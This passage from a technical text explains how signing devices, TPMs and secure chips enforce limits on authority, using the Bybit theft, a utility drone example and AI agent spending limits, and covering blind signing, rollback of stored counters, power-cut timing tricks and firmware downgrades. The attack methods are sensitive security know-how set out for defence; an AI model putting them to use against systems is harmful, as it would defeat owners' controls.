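The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 involved misuse of this kind without a stolen key. Bybit kept a large sum in a "cold wallet", whose signing keys stay offline. The wallet was a smart contract, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that moves the money once enough people have signed. Bybit's required at least three signatures, according to NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*. The staff held their keys in hardware wallets, small devices that sign without revealing the key.

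The signers prepared transactions on a website run by the supplier Safe{Wallet}. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, which summarises an interim report by the security firm Sygnia, says the attackers appear to have compromised a Safe developer's machine and used it to insert a script aimed at Bybit. When staff tried to make a routine transfer to another of the exchange's wallets, the website displayed that transfer but sent a different transaction to their devices. Approving it gave the attackers control of the wallet. Investigators later found the altered script in saved browser files. The copy on Safe's servers had disappeared two minutes after the attack, according to *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025).

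Sygnia had found no compromise of Bybit's own infrastructure at that stage, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. The keys had stayed in their devices, and authorized signers had used them. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the hardware device. Hardware wallets have often displayed a complex transaction as a hash or a hexadecimal string, which is hard to check. The industry calls approving a transaction in this form blind signing.

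A Safe transaction has ten fields, including a destination, an amount, a block of data and a field named "operation". An operation of 0 is an ordinary call to another contract. An operation of 1 runs the other contract's code with permission to overwrite the wallet's stored settings. The attackers' transaction, which is public, had a 1 where Bybit's signers expected a 0. A device that could read this field and refuse a 1 would have stopped the theft. The rule would need exceptions, since Safe also uses operation 1 for legitimate batches of payments, but a short list of permitted destinations could cover those.

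Reading only the data field would have made matters worse. The attackers had named the function in their contract "transfer", so the device would have displayed a transfer of zero tokens. The function actually replaced the stored address of the program that controlled the wallet. A device could have read every byte of the data without detecting this, because the function's effect depended on code at an address that the device could not examine.

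### What a device can check before it signs

A device can make its signature conditional on several things besides possession of the key, most commonly **the caller's identity**. The HSM in the control centre accepts signing requests only from an account with the right certificate. This blocks requests from other machines, such as an office printer or a visitor's laptop, but not from an attacker at level 2, who controls the signing server and therefore its certificate.

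A TPM can tie a secret to the software measurements in its boot registers, so that the secret becomes available only after the machine has started the approved software. This is called sealing, and disk encryption on laptops commonly relies on it. If a signing key is sealed as data, however, the TPM releases it to the host when the registers match, and from then on an intruder can take the copy in the host's memory. It is better to keep the key inside the TPM and attach the same condition to its use.

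**A second signature** brings in a party that the attacker may not control. The drone's secure element already requires one from the safety officer's smart card for a payload release. The protection depends on the two signers being independent. At Bybit, several people approved the transaction, but they all relied on the same website to see what they were approving.

Of these checks, only the one on **field values** examines the message itself, and it requires a device that can run custom code. Suppose the utility buys an HSM of that type and gives its grants a fixed layout for the drone's number, allowance, duration, epoch and nonce. The HSM can then reject any grant above 40 flights or 24 hours. It has to receive the whole grant and compute the hash itself. If the server could send the grant and the hash separately, an intruder could submit a grant within the limits for checking and the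 hash of one that exceeds them for signing.

The HSM and the drone must also read the grant in the same way. In JSON, a common text format for data, a message can contain the name "allowance" twice, first with 40 and then with 4,000. Some programs use the first value and others the last, so the HSM might approve 40 flights while the drone allows 4,000. Giving each field a fixed position and length avoids this. An intruder on the server could still request another 40-flight grant whenever the drone supplied a new nonce, unless the HSM also counted the grants.

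Ordinary TPMs make one small check on message content. A TPM signs its attestation reports with a restricted key, and every report begins with the same four bytes, which the designers reserved for that use. The TPM will not use that key to sign outside data that starts with those bytes, so the host cannot write a false report and have the TPM sign it.

### A TPM policy for releasing the payload

The conditions can be combined. Suppose the utility keeps the payload-release key in the TPM of the drone's host instead of in the secure element. The release mechanism has the matching public key and opens only on a signed order that contains a fresh nonce the mechanism generated. The utility wants the TPM to use the key only if the host started the approved software and the safety officer has signed that particular order.

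A TPM 2.0 stores such a rule as a single 32-byte number, the policy digest, which the utility can calculate in advance. Write *H* for SHA-256. The calculation starts from *P*<sub>0</sub>, which is 32 zero bytes, and adds the software condition:

*P*<sub>1</sub> = *H*(*P*<sub>0</sub> ‖ *c*<sub>PCR</sub> ‖ *sel* ‖ *D*)

Here *c*<sub>PCR</sub> is the code of the TPM command that checks the boot registers, *sel* lists the registers to include, and *D* is the hash of the values that the approved software leaves in them. The officer's condition comes next:

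*P*<sub>2</sub> = *H*( *H*(*P*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *c*<sub>signed</sub> ‖ *N*) ‖ *ref* )

where *c*<sub>signed</sub> is the code of the command that checks a signature, *N* identifies the officer's public key by its hash, and *ref* is a label such as "payload release". The utility creates the release key inside the TPM with *P*<sub>2</sub> as its policy. It also sets the attributes that tie the key to this one TPM, and switches off the alternative of using the key with a password. That last setting is easy to forget, and without it the policy would be optional.

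A release then proceeds as follows.

1. The host opens a policy session. The TPM returns a nonce *n* and sets the session's own digest to *P*<sub>0</sub>.
2. The host asks the TPM to check the registers. The TPM reads the actual values and updates the session digest by the formula for *P*<sub>1</sub>. If the host started any other software, the session can never reach *P*<sub>2</sub>.
3. The host sends *n* and the release order to the safety officer. The officer's smart card signs *H*(*n* ‖ *expiry* ‖ *cp* ‖ *ref*), in which *cp* is a hash of the exact command that the TPM is to carry out: sign, with this key, the hash of this order.
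4. The host passes the officer's signature to the TPM. The TPM verifies it, updates the session digest to *P*<sub>2</sub> and keeps *cp*.
5. The host asks the TPM to sign the order. The TPM checks that the session digest equals the key's policy, that the command matches *cp*, and that no register in the policy has changed since the check. Only then does it sign.

The nonce prevents the host from reusing an approval from an earlier session. The value *cp* is equally important but optional in the TPM specification. If the officer's software leaves it empty, the approval covers any message the host submits in that session, so the host could show the officer one order and have the TPM sign another.

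The register check does not stop an attacker who takes over the host after it has started. The officer's signature is then the only obstacle, because the TPM receives only a hash of the order and cannot check its contents. The attacker therefore has to get the officer to approve the wrong order, as Bybit's attackers had to do with its signers.

The policy also creates work for the utility, because each software update changes *D* and makes a key with a fixed *P*<sub>2</sub> unusable. To make updates easy, TPM 2.0 lets the policy contain a public key of the utility, and the TPM then accepts any register values that the utility has signed. Whoever holds the signing key can therefore approve any register values, which gives them as much power as the safety policy itself. A utility may also want an emergency alternative, joined to the main rule by "or", but an attacker then needs to satisfy only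 the easier of the two branches to use the release key.

### Checking bytes and judging intent

All these checks only compare bytes. The device can verify that an order contains tower 311 and was signed with the officer's key, but not that the officer meant tower 311 or understood that the order would release anything.

A trusted display, which is a screen that the signing device controls directly so the host cannot alter what it shows, closes part of this gap. The safety officer's smart card has no screen, so the officer would normally read the order on an office computer, which an intruder could control. A card reader with its own screen and button could display "Drone 14: release sensor 2 at tower 311" and compute the approval from the same bytes it had displayed. An intruder who controlled the computer could then no longer show the officer one tower and obtain a signature for another.

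The reader can do this only because the order has a fixed format with a few fields whose meaning never changes. Bybit's signers had a separate device with a screen, but it did not protect them. Their transactions could call any program on the blockchain, so no short line of text could reliably describe the effect. Bank transfers suit trusted displays much better, because an amount and an account number describe them almost completely. Since September 2019, EU payment rules have required that the code authorising an online transfer be specific to its amount and payee, and that the payer be able to see both. Some banks issue a reader that shows both on its own screen.

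Some errors cannot be detected from the bytes, even with a perfect display. A customer deceived by a fraudster will read the fraudster's account number, believe it is correct and press the button. The safety officer needs something to compare the screen with. If the job list comes from the same server the intruder controls, both the list and the order will contain tower 311, and even a careful officer will approve the order. A printed list or a telephone call to the line crew would help more here than a better chip.

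People also stop reading requests when they have to approve too many. An officer can check two payload releases a day, but nobody would read 144 lease renewals a day for each drone, and the utility rightly leaves those to a machine. Field rules suit frequent, uniform requests, and human approval is worth the effort for rare ones with serious consequences. Neither method works well for an AI agent that makes many unusual requests. If the agent requests a £400 payment to a supplier, a device can check the supplier and the amount against a list, but a payment for a false invoice that misled the agent would pass the same check.

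### What the opened Azure Integrated HSM lets outsiders verify

All of this assumes that the device follows its own rules, and buyers have generally had to trust the manufacturer or a certification laboratory on that. Microsoft has begun to publish the design of one device, the Azure Integrated HSM. This security chip is being built into Microsoft's new cloud servers so that a program can use a key on the same machine instead of sending each request across the network. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* announced that the firmware was available, with an independent audit report, and that the driver and the rest of the software would be released later through the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares data-centre designs.

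In October, Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle announced an OCP working group to write an open specification for such chips. A first draft was due around the group's summit of 12 to 15 October, with version 1.0 to follow, according to the press release *Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle Establish OCP Working Group* (Investing News Network). During the summit, Russinovich and Dighe (2026) presented the open-source technology as a joint effort to advance hardware security in *Open-source Integrated HSM for hardware security*. A specification would let several manufacturers build compatible chips, but it would not show that any one chip was sound.

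Published firmware lets outsiders check directly the promise that a device will not export its private keys. Microsoft's *Azure Integrated HSM Firmware*, the project's code repository, describes a chip with separate processors for secure start-up, cryptography and fast data traffic, and contains the source code for each. An outside expert can look for any command that returns a private key and examine how the chip separates one customer's keys from another's. Much of the code builds on Project Cerberus, an earlier open design for server security, so others have already read some of it. The repository also contains the tools to build a complete firmware image.

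A chip in a Microsoft data centre can attest to the firmware it is running by signing the firmware's hash. To check that the chip is running that image, a customer could build the image from the published source and compare hashes. This works only if Microsoft says which version of the source each production image came from, and if everyone who compiles that version gets identical bytes. At the end of April 2026, the repository had no published releases and its build instructions did not mention reproducible builds, so customers had no straightforward way to confirm that a server ran the published code.

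Published source code cannot show that the factory made the circuit as designed or that the enclosure resists laboratory attack. The certificates behind the attestation also have to come from someone who knows which chips are genuine, and here the maker and the operator are the same company. The repository describes the chip as designed to meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic devices, but only a validation certificate would show that a laboratory had tested the chip against the standard. Microsoft's claim that the design "makes trust verifiable rather than contractual" is too strong, because experts can inspect the published firmware but customers must still trust the silicon.

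The service also had narrower uses in its first months than the announcement suggested. Microsoft's *Azure Integrated Hardware Security Module overview*, as it stood in May 2026, describes a local cache whose keys disappear when the virtual machine restarts, so a long-lived key must also be stored elsewhere, such as in the central Managed HSM. Only Windows machines with at least eight processor cores could use the chip. Confidential virtual machines could not, although the April announcement had listed secure binding to confidential computing as a feature. Without that binding, an attacker who controlled the hypervisor could take over the customer's program and send requests in its name, even though the key stayed in the chip.

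The repository's term for the access a program gets to keys is "oracle access". In cryptography, an oracle answers queries without revealing how it produces the answers. Microsoft lists the operations as encryption, decryption, signing, key exchange and key derivation, and none includes a condition on the content of a message. A software agent on such a server could not copy the key that signs its payments, but it could have the chip sign any payment. To impose a limit, the owner would have to remove the agent's direct access to the key and add a component that checks each payment before the chip signs it.

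## Counting uses and preventing the return of old state

A component that enforces a limit on total use must keep a record of what it has already allowed, and that record must survive every restart and power cut. An attacker who can restore an earlier version of the record can use again whatever allowance was used since then.

### A genuine record restored after 28 flights

So far the drone's secure element has kept the whole authority state in its own memory. Suppose the utility buys a cheaper chip with room for little more than keys, and the chip stores the state as a file on the host's disk. The chip encrypts the file and attaches a MAC tag, using keys that never leave the chip, so the host can't read the file or alter it without being detected.

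At 08:00 the file contains an allowance of 40 flights, and an intruder with full control of the host copies it. The drone takes off every 12 minutes, so by 13:36 it has flown 28 times and the current file contains an allowance of 12. The intruder overwrites this file with the morning's copy and restarts the chip. The chip decrypts the copy, recomputes the tag and finds a match, because it made both the file and the tag. It then allows another 40 flights, for a total of 68. The intruder can repeat this until the grant expires, and every cryptographic check will succeed.

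Encryption made no difference because the intruder never needed to read the file, and neither a tag nor a signature shows whether a record is current. Weinhold describes the same problem with TPMs. Several versions of a sealed file may exist outside the TPM, and it will decrypt any of them if the cryptography is correct.

A running program can detect a rollback by keeping a hash of its latest data in protected memory. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains that an attacker can get round this by crashing the program, which erases the hash, and restoring old data to the disk before the program restarts. The restarted program can't tell whether the crash was part of an attack or an ordinary loss of power, such as from a flat battery.

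### Binding the record to a counter

A monotonic counter closes this gap. Suppose the chip has one, *M*, which reads 5,200 when the grant arrives. The chip now puts that reading into the record and computes the tag over everything:

*R* = (allowance 40, expiry, epoch, policy hash, 5,200)

*t* = MAC(*K*, *R*)

Each take-off raises *M* by one and produces a new record with the new reading. After 28 flights *M* is 5,228, and the current record contains that number and an allowance of 12. When the chip restarts and the host sends it a record, the chip does the following.

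1. It recomputes the tag. This stops the intruder from changing 5,200 to 5,228 in the old record.
2. It compares the number in the record with *M*. The morning's copy contains 5,200, so the chip rejects it.
3. It checks the allowance, the lease and the expiry, as before.

The intruder would have to lower *M* to make the old record acceptable, and the chip has no command for that.

If the counter is in another component, such as the host's TPM, the host relays the reading to the chip and could replay an old one. To prevent this, the chip has to send a nonce with its request, and the TPM has to sign the reading together with the nonce.

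An authority state may also be spread over several files, such as the allowance, the full text of the flight policy and a list of permitted towers. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The protected program hashes each file, hashes those results into one digest, and signs a hash of the digest joined to the counter reading. When it reads a file later, it verifies the signature, compares the counter readings and checks the file against the digest. Because one digest covers all the files, an attacker can't combine this afternoon's allowance with last month's policy.

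### A power cut between two writes

Every take-off now changes both the counter inside the chip and the file on the host's disk. The two changes can't happen at the same instant, and the power may fail between them.

If the chip raises the counter first, the power may fail after *M* becomes 5,229 but before the host saves the matching record. The newest record on the disk then contains 5,228, and the chip will always reject it. Parno, Lorch and colleagues point out in *Memoir* (2011) that one badly timed crash makes a program protected in this way permanently unusable. The drone would stay on the ground until the utility sent a new grant. The utility would also have to choose the number in that grant carefully, because if the control centre always replaced a lost record with a fresh 40, an intruder could cut the power deliberately to obtain one.

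The opposite order avoids the lockout. The chip prepares a record with an allowance of 11 and the number 5,229, and *M* rises only after the host saves it. If the power fails before *M* rises, the previous record still matches. But the host now controls whether the new record takes effect. If the chip has already issued the take-off tag, the intruder can cut the power before *M* rises, restart with an allowance of 12 and make a flight that isn't counted.

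Holding the tag back until *M* has risen removes that opportunity but leaves a less obvious one. The intruder can request a take-off, interrupt the chip before it raises *M*, and then make a harmless request that leaves the allowance at 12. This produces two genuine records numbered 5,229. The intruder then completes the take-off, which raises *M* to 5,229 and releases the tag, and restarts the chip with the record that still contains 12.

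Parno and colleagues considered a scheme that prevents this by storing a hash of the exact new record instead of a number. The program first computes the new record and an encrypted answer, and the host saves both. On a second request, the program stores the hash and reveals the answer. They rejected the scheme partly because it was slow. Their more serious objection was that an attacker can measure how long the program took, or how large its encrypted answer was, before deciding whether to make the second request. If a wrong password takes longer to process than a correct one, the attacker can abandon every wrong guess without using up an attempt.

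That objection matters much less for the drone. An intruder who learns from the timing that the chip was about to approve a take-off gains nothing, because the rotors won't start without the tag. A two-step scheme would probably be good enough for counting flights, even though it is unsafe for counting password guesses.

### Replaying the last request safely

Memoir, the system that Parno and colleagues built, allows the host to repeat its last request after a crash but never to replace it with a different one. The protected program stores a summary of all the requests it has received, in place of a count. The summary starts at *h*<sub>0</sub> = 0, and for the *n*th request *r<sub>n</sub>* it becomes

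*h<sub>n</sub>* = Hash(*h*<sub>*n*−1</sub> ‖ *r<sub>n</sub>*)

On the drone, the 29th take-off would go like this.

1. The host saves the current record, which contains *h*<sub>28</sub>, and the request *r*<sub>29</sub>, which contains the motor controller's nonce.
2. The chip checks the record's tag and compares its summary with the one in protected memory.
3. The chip writes *h*<sub>29</sub> to protected memory before it does any work on the request.
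4. It lowers the allowance to 11 and returns the take-off tag with a new record, which contains *h*<sub>29</sub>.

Suppose the power fails after step 3. The host still has the old record and the request. It submits both, and the chip computes Hash(*h*<sub>28</sub> ‖ *r*<sub>29</sub>). The result equals the stored *h*<sub>29</sub>, so this matches the request the chip had already accepted, and the chip carries it out again. If an intruder submits any other request, the hash is different and the chip refuses.

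Repeating the request is safe only if it gives the same result, so Memoir requires the program to be deterministic. Random numbers must come from a seed in the protected state, and the request must include the time. For the drone, the repeated request produces the same tag over the same nonce, and the motor controller accepts that tag only once. If the power cut also restarted the motor controller, it will have a new nonce and reject the old tag. The drone then loses one flight, which is tolerable because the error doesn't allow an extra flight.

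Memoir has machine-checked safety proofs that run to 5,816 steps. They show that the protocol prevents old state from returning, assuming that the protected program and the layer that isolates it are correct. Memoir's threat model covers an attacker who can control the disk and cut the power at any moment, but can't read memory chips or the processor's registers.

*Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) sets out three guarantees for any such scheme. An attacker can't present stale state as fresh. Once a program has accepted an input, it either continues with that input or never advances, which rules out the two records numbered 5,229. The program can also always resume after a loss of power.

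Ariadne provides all three while changing a single bit of permanent memory for each update. No scheme of this kind can change fewer, because the device could not distinguish the new state from the old if no protected bit changed. An ordinary binary counter often changes more bits. For example, going from 7 to 8 turns 0111 into 1000, which changes all four. In a Gray code, consecutive numbers differ in only one bit, so 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100. Changing fewer bits reduces wear on the memory, which matters most in cheap devices.

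Neither scheme is necessary if the state fits inside the chip. The drone's authority state takes perhaps a hundred bytes, which most secure elements can hold. The chip then protects the allowance directly, and its designer only has to make sure that an interrupted write leaves either the old value or the new one. The harder schemes are for larger states and for TEEs, which usually have no permanent memory of their own.

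### Detecting a rollback and recovering from one

Using a counter to detect an old record doesn't restore the current one. Chu and colleagues therefore define two levels of protection. A program is rollback-detecting if it always detects rollback attacks, and rollback-resistant if, after an attack, it always recovers to a state it could have reached without one.

Detecting a rollback turns it into a denial of service. An intruder who restores the morning's file grounds the drone instead of gaining 28 extra flights. This tradeoff would be a poor one for a hospital's patient records, but it is usually acceptable for an authority limit, because an intruder with full control of the host can ground the drone anyway by discarding its messages.

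Resisting a rollback requires another copy of the current data in a place the attacker hasn't reached. ROLLBACCINE, Chu and colleagues' system, copies disk writes to a backup machine without changes to the application. Programs already mark the few writes that must survive a crash, and only those wait for the backup to confirm. In most of the researchers' tests, which included a database and a distributed file system, this reduced speed by at most 19%. A simulated mail server, which marks many of its writes, lost 71% of its throughput.

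Chu and colleagues state that rollback resistance doesn't make a program correct. They give the example of a program that allows ten guesses at a PIN and keeps the count on disk. If the programmer forgets to force the new count onto the disk before checking the guess, an attacker can crash the machine after each check, before the count is saved, and keep guessing forever. No rollback has happened, because the disk never held the higher count. Issuing a take-off tag before lowering the allowance is the same mistake.

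### How fast counters run and how soon they wear out

Permanent memory is slow to write and wears out. Parno and colleagues' 2011 measurements of TPMs are old, but they show the scale of the problem. Reading permanent memory took 10 to 15 milliseconds and writing took 34 to 82. The memory was expected to survive about 100,000 writes. The TPM specification of the time also required monotonic counters to accept only one increment every five seconds.

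A counter's lifetime is the number of writes it can survive divided by the write rate. At one write a second, or 86,400 a day, a counter that can survive one million writes lasts 1,000,000 ÷ 86,400 = 11.6 days.

| Rate of use | 100,000 writes last | 1,000,000 writes last |
|---|---|---|
| 40 a day (the drone's flights) | 6.8 years | 68 years |
| One every five seconds | 5.8 days | 58 days |
| One a second | 28 hours | 11.6 days |
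| Ten a second (a busy software agent) | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

So a counter that would outlast the drone could fail within days in a server if every tool call by an agent raised it. An attacker can also wear out a counter if the device lets the host raise it at will.

Designers reduce the number of writes to permanent memory by reserving uses in blocks. The device writes "100 used" to permanent memory before the first use in a block, then counts to 100 in ordinary memory. After a power cut, it assumes that the whole block has been used. It may therefore overcount uses but never undercounts them, and permanent memory takes a hundredth of the wear. But the block has to be small compared with the limit. With blocks of 100, the first power cut would use up the drone's entire allowance.

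Memoir has a faster variant that avoids most writes by keeping the running summary in one of the TPM's boot registers and copying it to permanent memory at shutdown. The program mixes a secret value into every extension. Without it, an intruder could reset the machine and rebuild an earlier summary by feeding in the same requests. This variant makes two permanent writes per start. Parno and colleagues estimated that the memory would last over 136 years, which corresponds to roughly one start a day. The variant needs a backup power supply because the register loses its contents if the power fails without warning. If that happens, the program detects the loss from a stored marker and refuses to continue, so the lockout problem returns.

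### Why SGX lost its counters

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a TEE that runs programs in isolated areas of memory called enclaves. Its early versions included trusted counters that developers could use to guard against rollback. In the conference talk *ROTE*, Matetic (2017) criticised the counter service for its limited security guarantees and for being too slow for high transaction rates.

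The counters came from the management engine (ME), a small controller in Intel's chipsets that is separate from the processor core. An Intel account told Sam5 in *SGX enclaves*, a question on Intel's user forum, that the ME supplied both the counters and the clock and that the processor gave no direct protection against rollback. An enclave that used the counters therefore relied on a second component with its own firmware.

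Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, a support article last reviewed in August 2021, confirms that the Linux development kit lacks the counter functions in version 2.9 and later. Their dependence on the management engine is a plausible reason. Cloud providers run SGX mainly on Linux servers, and a function that needs a particular controller beside the processor is hard to guarantee on every server. Poor performance would also have made the service less worth keeping, but both explanations are inferences.

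Intel mentions that some cloud providers instead use a TPM for counters and a remote source for time. According to Burke and colleagues, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, newer TEEs that isolate whole virtual machines, have no trusted counters either, so their users have to add a TPM, an HSM or a counter service. A designer who puts an agent's spending limit in a cloud TEE therefore can't rely on the TEE's hardware to prevent rollback.

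### Keeping the count on several machines

Other computers can keep a record of the latest state in place of a local counter. In *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017), several SGX processors assist one another, so a restarted machine can check with the others which version of its state is current. An attacker can break the protection only by resetting all the participating machines to their initial state. *ROTE* reports much better performance than earlier solutions that wrote to local permanent memory.

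Resetting every machine may be impossible for an outside intruder, but a company that owns all the servers could do it in one maintenance window. A utility that distrusted its cloud provider would need to place some of the machines outside that provider.

A restarted machine also can't just adopt the newest value the others report. Suppose machines A, B and C each store an allowance of 12, and a write is complete when two of them confirm it. A program then writes 11.

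1. A receives the 11 and confirms. It then crashes and loses its memory.
2. A restarts and asks B and C, which haven't received the write yet. Both answer 12, and A adopts that.
3. B receives the 11 and confirms. With confirmations from A and B, the program considers the write complete.

Only B now stores 11. A later read of A and C returns 12 from both, so the drone has regained a flight without any attack on the cryptography. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) calls the simple method of recovery fundamentally unsafe and reports safety bugs in some earlier published designs.

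They also calculated how many machines are necessary. Let *k* be the largest number of machines that may fail, either by rolling back or by never recovering from crashes, and let *r* be how many of those may roll back. Let *b* be the number of healthy machines that may restart at some point. Reliable storage of a value is then possible if and only if the number of machines *n* satisfies

*n* ≥ 2*k* + min(*b*, *r*) + 1

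If one machine may fail and rollbacks never occur, three machines are enough. If that machine may roll back and others may restart for updates, the utility needs four. With two failures, it needs five machines in the first case and seven in the second.

The TEE-REX system removes the limit on how many machines may roll back. Restarted machines rebuild their state from the others, without trusted counters or durable storage. The system needs at least *d* + *c* + 1 machines, where *d* is the number that stop for good or never stop crashing, and *c* is the number that crash at least once. If machines crash too often, the system may stop responding, but it never returns an old value.

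TEE-REX stores a value that programs can read and write, rather than a true counter. Two copies of an agent could both read 12, approve an action and write 11, so two actions would be counted as one. The model also assumes that the programs using the storage follow the rules. An agent's own software would therefore have to go through a protected program that handles one request at a time. None of these schemes would help the drone in a valley without radio, because it can't reach the other machines.

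### Keys with a limited number of uses

When a device has to work alone, the cleanest approach is to attach the count to the key itself. In 2006, Sarmenta and colleagues at MIT proposed count-limited objects, which are keys or data that a TPM will use only while an associated counter is within a given range. A take-off key limited to 40 uses would produce 40 tags and then stop working, and the host would have no separate record of the count that could be restored from an old copy.

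They also showed how one TPM could support a very large number of counters, stored on the host's disk as the leaves of a hash tree. Each node above the leaves is the hash of the two nodes below it, and the TPM protects only the top hash. To raise one counter among a million, the TPM checks and recomputes a path of about 20 hashes, since 2<sup>20</sup> is just over a million. With that many counters, a software agent could have a separate limit for every tool and every supplier. TPMs of the time could support a simpler, log-based version of the counters, but count-limited keys required a few additions to the TPM's commands.

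Current TPMs can make use of a key conditional on a counter's value, but checking the counter doesn't raise it, so a hostile host could get a signature without incrementing the counter. Later revisions of TPM 2.0 added a stored value called a PIN Pass index, which counts successful authorisations and stops authorising at a set limit. A key whose policy requires that authorisation can therefore be used only a limited number of times, at least until someone with permission to write the index resets it.

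A use limit would also have helped in the control centre, where an intruder on the signing server could collect millions of signatures in a morning. Ten drones need 10 grants and 1,440 lease renewals a day. If the HSM limited the key to 1,500 signatures a day, the intruder could get no more than that, and the utility would probably notice when its own renewals began to fail. The limit wouldn't restrict what those signatures authorised, so the field checks would still have to do that.

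### Spending limits on payment cards

Payment cards have enforced limits offline for decades. A chip card that follows EMV, the standard named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, contains a 16-bit transaction counter. The counter rises by one with each transaction and can't pass 65,535. The card includes the count in a MAC that only the card and the bank can compute, so the bank can recognise a repeated transaction.

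The bank can also limit what the card may approve without a connection. Suppose it allows five offline payments before the card must try to connect, and eight at most. On an aircraft with no link to the ground, the card still approves the sixth to eighth payments, but the ninth fails. Cards can track the total amount spent offline in the same way. When the card next reaches the bank and verifies its reply, the offline counts reset to zero.

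This is close to what the drone needs in its valley. The transaction counter only rises, but the offline counts fall whenever the bank approves it. The limit is therefore only as secure as the key that authenticates the bank's reply, and the question of who may refill an allowance belongs with the question of who may renew or revoke authority.

Cards also had to solve the power problem early, because a customer can pull a card out of the reader at any moment. A well-written card records a PIN attempt before it compares the PIN, so a thief can't avoid the count by removing the card as soon as a guess fails. On Java Card, a common platform for card software, the count remains even when the card undoes the rest of an interrupted transaction. For the same reason, Memoir updates its summary before it runs a request.

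### The iPhone 5c and passcode attempts

A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possible values, so the security of a phone that uses one depends on limiting the number of guesses. With ten guesses, a thief has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a randomly chosen code. The iPhone 5c, released in 2013, could erase itself after ten failed attempts, but it stored the record of those failures in ordinary flash memory, outside the main processor.

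In 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge showed that restoring an earlier copy of an iPhone 5c's flash memory also restored the used passcode attempts. Earlier that year, while the FBI was trying to open a San Bernardino attacker's iPhone 5c, its director had said publicly that this method didn't work. Skorobogatov estimated that trying every four-digit code would take about 40 hours. At the same rate, a six-digit code could take a hundred times as long, or more than five months.

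The phone's count of guesses failed because its storage accepted an older genuine copy, as the drone's disk did after 28 flights. The encryption still worked. The attacker couldn't read the key out of the main processor, so he still had to run every guess on that phone. He had physical access, which the intruder in the drone's host didn't need.

Apple phones released since autumn 2020 keep the count of passcode attempts in a separate storage chip, according to Apple's published description of its platform security. The chip holds what Apple calls counter lockboxes, each containing an attempt counter, its maximum, and a secret that the phone needs to decrypt the user's data. The chip raises the counter at each attempt, releases the secret only for the right passcode, and erases the lockbox when the counter passes the maximum. Restoring an old copy of the phone's flash memory no longer gives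 an attacker more attempts, because the counter and the secret are stored in the separate chip.

The important choice was to put the counter and the secret in the same chip. If a protected counter reported its reading to a processor that held the secret, an attacker could attack the report instead of the counter. The drone's secure element likewise both holds the MAC key for take-off tags and enforces the allowance that limits the key's use.

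### Old firmware is old state too

A manufacturer's signature on a firmware version stays valid even after someone finds a flaw in the firmware, so an attacker who can install an old version can bring the flaw back. If the old firmware belongs to the secure element that keeps the count, this could undo every other protection in this section.

Devices prevent the return of old software by storing the lowest version they will accept. Some chips record this version in fuses, which they can burn but never restore. A row of 32 fuses allows 32 increases over the life of the chip, so manufacturers usually burn one only when a release fixes a serious flaw. Other devices store the version in a replay-protected memory block, an area of a standard flash storage chip. The storage chip shares a key with the protected software and accepts a write only with a valid message authentication code (MAC) over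 the data and the chip's current write count. An old write command fails because the count has since increased. For reads, the software sends a new nonce with each request and checks that the chip's authenticated reply contains it, so an old reply also fails.

Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026) note in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* that many vehicles already have such a block. Their toolkit, Keyfort, extends the small trusted firmware layer that manages TEEs on processors with the open RISC-V design. After a program is updated, Keyfort must reject every earlier version, and the program's stored state must pass to the new version without both versions being active at once. Otherwise an update would give an agent two copies of its allowance. The part of Keyfort that prevents the return of old state is about 160 lines of code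 and slowed programs by less than 1.5% in the researchers' tests.

### Going back on purpose

A strict ban on old state also stops the owner from undoing a mistake. Suppose the utility installs version 13 of the flight policy and finds that it prevents the drones from taking off in light rain. The quickest repair is to return to version 12, but a counter that only rises blocks version 12 whether an operator or an intruder restores it.

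Burke and colleagues argue that earlier systems were wrong to treat every rollback as an attack, because administrators routinely restore an earlier release when a new one fails. They also show that adding a "restore" command on top of a counter isn't enough, because the administrator has to choose from a list of earlier versions, and that list is itself stored data. An attacker who controls the storage can supply an old list with its matching signature. The list might offer a version that the owner has since banned, and the counter would not reveal this because it protects only the current state.

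The Rebound system protects the history of the state in the same way as the current state. A reference monitor, in Anderson's sense, handles every change. Rebound treats an authorised rollback as a new update that restores old content, so the counter still rises. The new sealed state covers the restored content, the list of versions still eligible for restoration, and a log entry recording who was responsible and why. The owner can remove a version from the list, and from then on nobody can restore it.

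The researchers tested Rebound on GitLab CI, a service that builds and releases software automatically. It added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to the build time of complex ones. After 100 releases, restoring a version still took between half a second and one second for each object. Those delays are trivial for a policy change. However, applications need small changes to use Rebound, and it still needs a trusted counter.

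For an authority state, the operator also has to choose which fields to roll back. When the drone returns to the text of policy version 12, its allowance must stay at 12 flights and its revocation epoch at 7. Restoring the whole state from the last day version 12 was in force would refill the allowance and might revive grants that the utility had cancelled. Ordinary backup tools restore everything together, so an honest administrator in a hurry could do what the intruder did at 13:36. Rebound can restore selected objects, but someone has to put the allowance in a separate object and write a rule that prevents its rollback.

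## Trusted time and the expiry of authority

A counter can stop the drone from making a 41st flight, but it can't stop the drone from making its 18th a week after the grant expired. Enforcing expiry requires a clock, and stopping that clock helps an attacker as much as resetting the counter would.

### Order, elapsed time and calendar time

Questions about time come in three kinds: which of two events happened first, how long ago something happened, and what the date is. The utility needs the order of events to tell whether policy version 13 replaced version 12 or the reverse. It needs elapsed time for a ten-minute lease. It needs calendar time for a certificate's expiry date and for a rule such as "no flights near tower 311 before 1 August", when the nesting season ends.

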